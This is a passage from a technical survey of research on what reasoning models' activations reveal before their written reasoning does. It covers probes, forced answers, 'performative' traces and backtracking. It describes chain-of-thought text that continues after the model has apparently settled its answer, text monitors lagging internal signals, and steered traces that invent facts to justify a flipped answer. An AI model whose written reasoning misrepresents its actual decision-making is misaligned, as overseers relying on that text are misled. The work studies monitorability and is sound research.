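Suppose we stop the pens trace with bags of 3 just after the slip "3 × 14 = 32". A model forced to answer there has to subtract and divide without writing out the steps, and it might say 7, which is 20/3 rounded up. Rollouts from the same point would mostly reach the fraction, recheck the product and end at 10. Both estimates are correct, because the first measures the answer the model would give immediately and the second measures the answer it would usually reach if it kept reasoning.

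A well-fitted probe approximates the rollout distribution as far as the activations allow, because each finished trace in its training data is one rollout from each of its prefixes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes this link explicit by training probes to predict the share of rollouts that reach a correct answer. The three estimates above instead concern the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

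Researchers choose a method largely by how much compute it takes. Rollouts need dozens of full continuations for each prefix, forced answering needs one short continuation, and a trained probe needs almost nothing beyond the activations. Most of the evidence on early answers therefore comes from forced answering and probes.

### Reading the final answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared both methods with a monitor, a model that reads only the text of the trace. They used the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The four-option questions came from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the trace up to some paragraph and named the option the reasoning model seemed to be leaning towards. It was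 told not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early.

Ordinary linear probes failed at this task. Trained on R1's activations at single tokens, the best one named the final answer 31.9% of the time on MMLU, averaged over positions, when chance was about 28%. The team then tried an attention probe, which gives each token in the prefix a weight and adds up the weighted activations:

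$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i \le t} \alpha_i W h_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q \cdot h_j)}$$

The probe learns both the vector $q$, which picks out the informative tokens, and the matrix $W$, which reads the answer from them. It scored 88.0%. To check that the probe wasn't working out the answers by itself, the team trained another on random labels, and that one scored 28.2%. This is a weak check, because no probe trained on random labels could do well on new questions, however powerful it was. A better reason to trust the probe is that it's far too simple to answer general-knowledge questions by itself.

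The model probably doesn't keep its answer readable at every token, which would explain the gap between the two probes. The vector at a mid-paragraph comma, for example, mainly has to help produce the next word. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when predicting whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful response. Probes that read only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, and their output changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Taking the maximum over the tokens so far raised the AUROC to 0.93.

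On MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering were both accurate from the start of the trace, and the probe beat chance while R1 was still processing the question. The monitor became accurate much later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA Diamond, the three methods started near chance and improved roughly together.

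Boppana and colleagues summarise the contrast with a gap measure. They plot the accuracy of each method against position in the trace, smooth the curves, and take the difference between the slopes, averaged over the trace:

| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

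If the probe's accuracy rose steadily from 85% to 95% over a trace while the monitor's rose from 10% to 90%, the slopes would be 0.10 and 0.80 and the gap 0.70. The measure compares rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. R1's 0.012 on GPQA Diamond therefore means that the text and the activations became informative at about the same pace, not that they were equally informative. The monitor's cautious instructions also widen the gap on easy questions, since a monitor told to guess more readily would have named an option sooner. GPT-OSS falls in the middle on GPQA Diamond, so the split between easy and hard questions is less clear than R1's figures suggest.

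Probes also predict the answer more accurately in larger models. On MMLU, the team trained attention probes for four smaller models distilled from R1. Average accuracy rose from 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% for the one with 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1. The smallest model's answer was barely readable at first and became clear only in the second half of the trace. Bigger models probably know more of the answers outright. But the distilled models differ from R1 in more than size, since they started out as Qwen models and learned from R1's traces.

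### Tasks where the answer arrives late

For some questions, the final answer can't be read from the model's activations until the model has finished working it out. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on those tasks. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small non-linear network that takes a single activation and uses the model's own output matrix to predict the final answer.

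In the parity task, the model has to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The models solve it by counting along the sequence in the trace. For the model trained on the tasks, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the three digits before the last, which is about chance, and 0.97 after the last digit. Qwen3-32B showed the same jump. An odd count can still turn even at the next digit, so counting doesn't determine the answer until the last digit.

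On commonsense questions and MMLU, Xu and colleagues did find that the probe's accuracy jumped within the first few tokens, which fits the results for R1. They describe this early signal as a vague gist, because the probe was less accurate than the model was when it answered without a trace. That comparison is suggestive at best, because a better probe might have extracted more information about the answer from the same activations.

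One practical use of this difference between tasks is to stop the trace once the answer is clear. Boppana and colleagues simulated this *early exit* by stopping at the first point where the probe's top probability passed a threshold and taking the probe's answer. For R1 on MMLU, a threshold of 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy, with 50% fewer tokens. This works only if the probe's confidence can be trusted. R1's probes were well calibrated (answers given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time), but the GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA Diamond.

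Xu and colleagues checked the probe after only five tokens. If its confidence was already close to 100%, they switched off thinking mode and had the model answer directly. With their stricter threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped the trace on 16.2% of the commonsense questions and 12.4% of the MMLU questions, but never on parity. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by 0.03 points.

### From a readable answer to a performance

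The title *Reasoning Theater* hints at a stronger conclusion. Boppana and colleagues call a trace *performative* when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing that. The inference has three premises:

1. The final answer is readable from the activations early on.
2. A readable answer is a settled one.
3. The text that follows reads as though the question were still open.

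If all three claims hold, the later text isn't the deliberation it appears to be. The answer is readable early in large models on easy multiple-choice questions, but not on parity questions. Whether the text seems undecided depends on the reader, and the monitor was instructed to hold back, but text that goes through the same four options three times would seem undecided to most readers.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same mismatch step by step in nine models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text so far. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied widely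 by task, from 91% for one model on formal logic problems to 4% for another on a planning task.

The team sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. In the most common type, which covered 58.0% of them, the text went on but the logit-lens reading barely changed. The team interprets this as the model continuing to write after it has committed to an answer. Replacing the text of such steps changed the accuracy of the final answer by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. Part of that difference may arise because these steps tend to come late, so cutting there leaves more of the trace intact.

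The 61.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a ten-step trace that states its answer only at the end, a reading that stayed at zero would match the text on nine of the ten steps. The method also tracks the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would count as uncommitted. The type described as continued writing requires only a mismatch and a flat reading. Taken literally, this definition would also include steps where the answer is already in the text but the logit lens shows another word the model is about to write. The replacement test is better evidence that much of this text has little effect on the answer.

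Neither study directly tests the assumption that a readable answer is settled, and one of R1's traces gives a reason to doubt it. The question asked for the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe's confidence climbed to 90% for option B, which would have been right in Python 2. Then, at step 38, R1 considered the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

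### The final answer or the next word

A more basic worry is that a probe may also be detecting which name the model is about to write, rather than which answer it leans towards. Just before a model writes a name, its activations have to represent that name, whether or not it turns out to be the answer. A trace that weighs several candidates mentions the eventual answer along the way, so a probe could score well just by detecting the next candidate to appear.

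*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two possibilities with synthetic puzzles in which nothing on the surface distinguishes the right candidate from the others. Qwen3.5-4B, with thinking mode off, wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. From the correct traces, the researchers took the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on the activation at that token to predict the next mention $M$, and another of the same design to predict the final answer $F$.

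The two probes have different guessing rates. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right one would score $1/(K-1)$. Han and colleagues subtract each guessing rate, or null, and call the difference the *emission gap*:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \Big[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big]\Big] - \Big[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K}\big]\Big]$$

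The probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, against a null of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer managed 22.1%, against a null of 18.6%:

$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) = 0.732 - 0.035 \approx 0.70$$

The activations therefore carried the next word very clearly and the final answer hardly at all. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 0.575. Han and colleagues also probed for the final answer around the point where Qwen3.5-4B first wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. On these puzzles, a high score for the final answer mostly means that the model is about to write it.

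This weakens the early-decoding results only to a limited extent, though. These probes read one token each, and single-token probes had failed even on MMLU, where other methods could read the answer. Han and colleagues did check that their probe could detect an answer. When they added the right candidate's own representation to the activations at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy on the final answer rose to 31.7%. But the model might encode its answer in a different direction. It's also quite possible that the model had no answer yet, since the puzzles have to be worked out and a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance.

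Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their own finding. They ran Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, gave it MMLU questions, and used an attention probe that reads the whole prefix, as Boppana's team had done. They tested it wherever the next option letter in the trace differed from the final answer, so that one prediction could not stand in for the other. The table shows how far each probe beat the baseline of always naming the most common letter, over 467 questions:

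| | Next letter | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | +0.230 | +0.628 |
| Layer 31 | +0.173 | +0.576 |

Here the model's final answer was much easier to decode than the next option letter it would mention. The probe already predicted the final answer well above baseline (+0.402) before any option letter had appeared in the trace. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5%, so it detected the model's answer rather than working out the correct one. The two signals' sizes are not strictly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next letter keeps changing.

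The team changed the model, task, probe, positions and thinking mode between the puzzles and the MMLU test. They tried to isolate the cause of the different results by running two models on both tasks, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles. In an exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B, the final answer was also ahead of the next mention on MMLU, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference.

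How much of the trace the probe uses may matter more. Han and colleagues tried to reproduce early decoding on the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with a probe that used only the most recent 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the trace, its accuracy was 29.4%, barely above a baseline of 26.7%. Boppana and colleagues' probe for the same model used the whole prefix and averaged 64% accuracy over all positions. The answer may be decodable at only a few tokens, which a short window will usually miss.

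### What forced answering adds

Forced answering partly meets this objection. The added text makes the next token a final answer, rather than a candidate the model was only about to mention. The method also doesn't use a trained probe, which might have picked up the wrong signal. Forced answers were also accurate early in R1's MMLU traces, so the early answer there is not just an artefact of the probe.

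A weakness of this method is that the added text forces a model to commit when it would have kept deliberating. The model may work out an answer on the spot or fall back on whichever option the trace was just discussing. In the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace while the probes kept improving. Boppana and colleagues suspect that these models relied too heavily on whatever they were computing when interrupted.

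In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. They dropped traces where the model was right without reasoning or gained little confidence from it. This excluded many of the easy questions on which R1 looked most performative.

Confidence in these traces tended to jump instead of climbing steadily. With $p_i$ as the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$, the team defines the *commitment boundary* as the sentence with the largest rise:

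$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the tokens in that model's traces, depending on the benchmark, but after only 13% to 23% in Gemma 4's. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the question's difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty.

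To test whether the later text matters, they altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on AIME 2025 and forced an answer again. This is how often the original answer survived:

| Numbers altered | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven. For the left-hand column, the team cut the trace at the boundary, so no later text remained to repair the damage. For the right-hand column, the model could still read the intact first part. The test shows that the text up to the boundary is usually enough to produce the answer. It is weaker evidence about the value of rechecking, since a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. A fairer test of the later text would be to damage the first part, let the model continue, and measure how often it recovers.

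When the team used probes for the commitment boundary to stop traces early, GPT-OSS 20B kept 98% of its accuracy on MATH-500 with 26% fewer tokens. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% with only 6% fewer tokens, so the text after the model appears to commit to an answer sometimes still improves accuracy.

We could learn more by combining forced answering with rollouts from the same prefix:

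| If stopped | If left to continue | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives A | Nearly always ends at A | The rest of the trace isn't needed for the answer |
| Gives something else | Nearly always ends at A | The rest of the trace does work the model can't skip |
| Gives A | Often ends elsewhere | A is a leaning that the trace may still overturn |

Only the first row fits the idea of a performance. Boppana and colleagues did not run the rollouts, but their probes partly substitute for them, and high confidence from both a calibrated probe and forced answering is decent evidence for the first row. Even then, the remaining text might have a use besides determining the answer. Checking the work is still useful when the model is 90% confident, and Scalena and colleagues suggest that the text could also adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions.

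It's also unclear whether reasoning models use the early answer that probes find. Han and colleagues tried steering towards a different answer, but their method had no effect even at the point where the model states its answer, so they drew no conclusion from it. In an exploratory experiment on the puzzles, they replaced the whole activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone.

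### Answers fixed before the trace begins

There is better causal evidence for models that are not trained to reason at length. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at the last token before the trace, where any answer the activations contain must come from the question alone. They tested five instruction-tuned models on four yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they averaged the activations at that token over questions the model went on to answer "yes", subtracted the average for "no", and used the resulting direction as a probe. These are the results for the two largest models:

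| Task | Gemma 2 9B (AUROC) | Qwen 2.5 7B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Sports plausibility | 0.956 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 0.778 |

Across the five models, writing a trace improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so it makes sense that less of the answer was available beforehand. A linear probe could succeed here, unlike in R1's traces, because it always read the same position.

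Cox and colleagues then steered the model by adding the direction at every token it generated. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same size. At high strengths, the random directions flipped about half of the answers, as expected if the model were guessing. Some of the flipped traces contained invented facts to support the new answer, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. These results show that the direction influences the answer. They don't show that the direction's value before the trace had already fixed the answer, because the steering continued throughout the trace.

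Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a readable answer is settled. When the team replaced the trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the trace. But when the team substituted a trace containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, even though the final answer on that task was almost perfectly readable beforehand.

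Cox and colleagues also steered a reasoning model, but few of its answers flipped, whether they used the probe direction or random directions. Longer traces may give a model more chances to correct for the steering, or its early answer may have less influence on its final answer.

### Right answers in failed traces

An answer can also be recovered from the activations when the model is not leaning towards it. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) showed this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* by patching activations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They first had a model solve a problem step by step. Then they gave it the same problem, told it to state only the answer, and replaced the activation at the end of that prompt with one from a token in the trace.

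Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with a trace and 8.7% without one. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those where the trace had ended in a wrong answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was 99.7%. When the team replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still succeeded.

These figures are less surprising than they look, because a typical trace of about 180 tokens, patched at every other layer, allows nearly 3,000 attempts, and a single success is enough. The successful patches often made the model write out its reasoning even though it was instructed not to. In Llama, patches from verbs in the trace worked about 42% of the time, while patches from the numbers going into a calculation worked only 13% of the time. Patches from early in the trace also worked better than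 later ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the activations carried a finished answer. In many cases, the patch probably transferred an understanding of the problem, or just a tendency to work through it, and the model then solved the problem itself.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. They labelled each activation in a trace as recovering if patching it in produced the right answer, and as failed otherwise. For each question, they averaged the two groups and combined the averages into a direction:

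$$d \propto c^{+} - 0.5\,c^{-}$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the average of the recovering activations and $c^{-}$ is the average of the failed ones. They then rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along $d$ without changing its length, and let the model answer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| With a trace | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards $d$ | 85% | 86% |

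The rotated models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, about a tenth as many as with a trace. They also correctly answered most of the questions they had previously missed both with and without a trace.

This doesn't mean that the models had been leaning towards those answers. Building $d$ requires the correct answer to label each activation. On a multiple-choice question, averaging the activations that lead to the right letter may do little more than encode that letter in the direction. The arithmetic tasks are more interesting because the models still wrote out short calculations. But averaging the directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than answering directly. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict each direction from the prompt alone, but this didn't help either.

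## How that leaning changes, and what backtracking shows

Researchers who can estimate a model's leaning at any point in a trace can also measure how much each step changes it. A *belief update* is the change in the distribution over final answers from one prefix to the next. This update can happen without any mention in the text, and a model can also write "Wait, that's wrong" and still favour the same answer.

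### Measuring an update

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measure the size of an update by adding up the changes in probability across all answers and halving the total:

$$J_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p_{k+1}(a) - p_k(a)|$$

Here $p_k(a)$ is the share of rollouts from step $k$ that end at answer $a$. Suppose that, with bags of 5, a step lowers the pens model's probability of the wrong answer, 4, from 70% to 20% and raises its probability of the right answer, 6, from 30% to 80%. Then $J = 0.5$, because 50 percentage points have moved from 4 to 6. If the probability of 6 later fell back to 30% and then returned to 80%, the model would have moved a total distance of 1.5 but ended only 0.5 from where it started. Dividing the second distance by the first gives one third, which measures how direct the trace was.

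Many researchers track only the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and so miss some of the largest updates. If a model moves from 90% for 4 and 10% for 6 to the reverse, entropy is unchanged even though the most likely answer has switched. In tests on sixteen open models, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found traces that had the same final answer and similar entropy throughout, but whose distributions had moved quite differently.

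Latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate work in activations instead of writing it out, can also change which answer they favor. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reversal when one option leads for at least three steps in a row and another option then does the same and becomes the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases for one version of the model. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the reversals were not just noise.

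### A test for coherent updating

Probability theory limits how a rational forecaster's beliefs can move. A forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today. The expected next belief must therefore equal the present one:

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{t+1} \mid b_t] = b_t$$

A sequence of beliefs is a *martingale* if the average next belief equals the current one. Suppose a forecaster gives an answer 60%, and the next step of reasoning will either raise that to 80% or lower it to 30%. In a martingale, the rise happens 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. If it happens 80% of the time, the average next belief is 70%, and the forecaster is drifting towards the answer it already favoured, which suggests entrenchment. If it happens only 40% of the time, the average is 50%, which suggests that the forecaster had overreacted to earlier evidence.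 A single trace can't fail this test, because what the reasoning turned up may justify any one change.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, apply the test to many questions at once with a regression:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The score is the slope $\beta_1$, which is zero for a coherent forecaster. If questions that start at 20% end at 10% on average, and those that start at 80% end at 90%, the slope is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. If they end at 30% and 70% instead, the slope is about −0.33.

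The team tested six models, each with three system prompts, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step on forecasting and 0.103 on the contested opinions. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, which fits entrenchment better than the other possible explanation for a positive score, that the models started out underconfident and were right to grow more confident.

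The main weakness is that GPT-4o estimated the beliefs by reading the text. Models may write more assertively as they approach a conclusion, whatever their activations contain. Random errors in the estimates can't easily explain the result, because they bias the slope in the opposite direction. If GPT-4o reads a starting belief as too high, its next reading will tend to be lower. The team did not systematically study models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, although R1 was one of the six and also had positive scores.

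*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports a related test without reasoning traces, in which Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly sampled answers to commonsense questions. Its probabilities drifted at first, then stabilised once enough of its earlier answers had accumulated.

Researchers also have to choose which estimate of belief to test. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, point out that rollout estimates pass automatically. The estimate before a step is already an average over everything the model might write next, so its expected change is zero however badly the model reasons. The accuracy of forced answers can drift, but this isn't necessarily irrational. We expect a model's forced answer to improve as it works through a sum, and anyone who knows the right answer can predict the improvement.

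The gap between the two estimates shows whether stopping early would help. In the team's example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending at the right answer if they continue. Stopping now would raise that chance to 75% for one trace and lower it to 25% for the other.

Zhou and colleagues also show that announcing an error can greatly change a model's immediate answer while hardly changing its final one. They took 90 points where a small distilled R1 model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence that began with "Wait", claimed an earlier error, and gave a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right only 32.2% of the time. When left to continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

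### Reconsidering with and without doubt

If written reconsiderations reflect real uncertainty, they should be rarer in traces where the model's leaning is settled. Boppana and colleagues tested this with their probes for R1's final answer. They had the monitor label *inflection points*, steps where the text backtracks, reconsiders or announces a realisation. They then separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

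| Inflections per 100 steps | Confident throughout | All other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Realisation | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Inflections were more than twice as common per step in traces where the probe was less confident, so longer traces don't explain the difference. If inflections were purely a matter of style, the two rates should have been similar. This is decent evidence that reconsiderations go with real uncertainty across traces. But Boppana and colleagues overstate it when they describe inflections as occurring "almost exclusively" in traces with large belief shifts. Even the confident traces had two per 100 steps, and many of those may be habit. A hard question might also both unsettle the answer and prompt more cautious language.

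The team then looked within traces for a link between inflections and shifts in the probability of the leading answer. They counted a shift whenever that probability changed by 20% between consecutive steps, and checked whether an inflection followed a shift within ten steps, or a shift followed an inflection. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, inflections tended to come before the shifts. Changing the threshold or the window length altered the results substantially.

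These findings are compatible. A trace on a hard question could contain five belief shifts and five reconsiderations, scattered independently. It would add to the correlation between the two across traces, yet none of its reconsiderations would mark a belief shift. Frequent use of "Wait" therefore makes it more likely that the model's beliefs shifted during the trace, but a particular "Wait" doesn't reliably show when.

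### How often rechecking changes the answer

Most rechecks don't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every candidate answer in 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight reasoning models. Over 90% of the time, the next candidate was the same as the one before, and switches from a wrong answer to a right one mostly made up less than 2%. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models also rechecked more on the easier benchmarks, which is hard to explain if doubt prompts rechecking. However, the count begins at the first candidate answer, so it misses earlier corrections, such as redoing 3 × 14 after reaching 20/3.

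Training may help explain the habit. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on traces cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Accuracy was about 4 points higher after training on the traces with the most rechecking than after training on those with the least. Nearly all of that gain came from getting the first answer right more often, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. A model could therefore learn to recheck constantly from data that improves its accuracy for other reasons.

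Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, found signs that models learn to write "wait" more easily than they learn to use it well. They compared two 32-billion-parameter models with the same base, one distilled from R1 on about 800,000 examples and the other fine-tuned on about 1,000. In each trace, they found the point where the probability of the right answer jumped most and looked at each "wait" before it. The model fine-tuned on fewer examples wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often, but each "wait" from the distilled model was roughly four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points. Hwang and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and that they did not test the effect of individual "wait" tokens.

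More drastic changes of approach don't reliably help either. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a small Qwen model solved MATH-500 problems correctly in 14.4% of traces where it changed strategy and 32.7% of the rest. Part of the gap arises because the model changes strategy more often on hard problems, but about 8 points remained after the researchers controlled for the problem. A change of strategy is thus often a sign that the attempt is going badly, but not necessarily the cause. When the researchers told the model to reconsider and try again, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

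### Where backtracking comes from

Base models, which have learned only to predict text, rarely backtrack. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this behaviour by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with the version distilled from R1. They collected 300 traces from the distilled model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model over the same text, averaged its layer-10 activations at the tokens 8 to 13 places before each backtrack, and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in activation space.

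Adding this direction to the distilled model's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the distilled model itself had a comparable effect, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already represents something, perhaps a more abstract property of the text, that the distilled model has learned to respond to by backtracking.

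Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the direction simply encodes the word "Wait", and found that it gave no significant direct boost to "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers boosted these words but were worse at producing backtracking. Because the team measured backtracking by counting such words, the original direction must still raise the probability of "wait", but it does so through the computation in later layers.

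The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active across much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Even random noise made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though far less than the direction did.

The result also comes from one distilled model, and the type of training seems to matter. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models by letting the base model write the text and using the reasoning model's activations to decide when to steer the base model towards behaviours such as backtracking. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it was distilled. They conclude that reinforcement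 learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Ward's distilled model may combine the two, using a representation from the base model in a behaviour it learned during distillation.

### Confidence and commitment

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models backtrack when their confidence is low. They looked at *answer proposals*, sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. They used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on five mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed it about five to nine times on average. The next word was one like "Wait" or "But" at least half of the time after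 a proposal partway through the trace, but about 2% of the time or less after the last proposal.

To compute the *confidence direction*, the team asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ones. To compute the *commitment direction*, they subtracted the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. They then added or subtracted each direction and measured the change in the probability of a backtracking word (in percentage points) and in the model's stated confidence.

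| Model | Direction | Backtracking, subtracted / added | Stated confidence, subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +36 / −22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +26 / −30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | Confidence | +42 / −22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3 | Commitment | +40 / −24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Distilled R1 | Confidence | +40 / −34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| Distilled R1 | Commitment | +43 / −38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

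Both directions control backtracking about equally well, but the commitment direction barely changes stated confidence. So lower confidence can cause backtracking, but the likelihood of backtracking can also change with little change in the confidence the model reports. The confidence ratings were often near 9 already, which limits how far any direction could raise them.

The confidence and commitment directions are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122. Some of that separation may come from the method, since the team read one direction at the end of the confidence question and the other at the end of the proposal. But the logit lens suggests that they encode different things. In Olmo 3, the confidence direction runs from words such as "flawless" to words such as "questionable". The commitment direction runs from the marker that ends the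 reasoning to words like "However", so it seems more closely tied to the choice of the next token.

The effect lasts beyond a single word. When the team kept adding the confidence direction from a mid-trace proposal onwards, the remaining text was 1,323 tokens shorter on average, with little loss of accuracy. Adding it from the start of the trace was riskier. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model became overconfident at early steps where backtracking would have helped.

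It's less clear how much the models use this direction when nobody steers them. In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, activations further along the confidence direction correlated with stopping (0.49 and 0.64). In the distilled R1 model, the correlation was zero, although steering worked there too. The models also sometimes wrote that they had spent long enough on the problem and stopped, so high confidence isn't necessary for stopping.

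### Two reasons to write "Wait"

To separate a "Wait" prompted by an inconsistency from a habitual one, researchers could extend the earlier comparison of bags of 3 and bags of 5 with versions where the product is right, and start the rollouts just after the division:

| | Product right (42) | Product wrong (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Bags of 3 | 30/3 = 10 | 20/3 |
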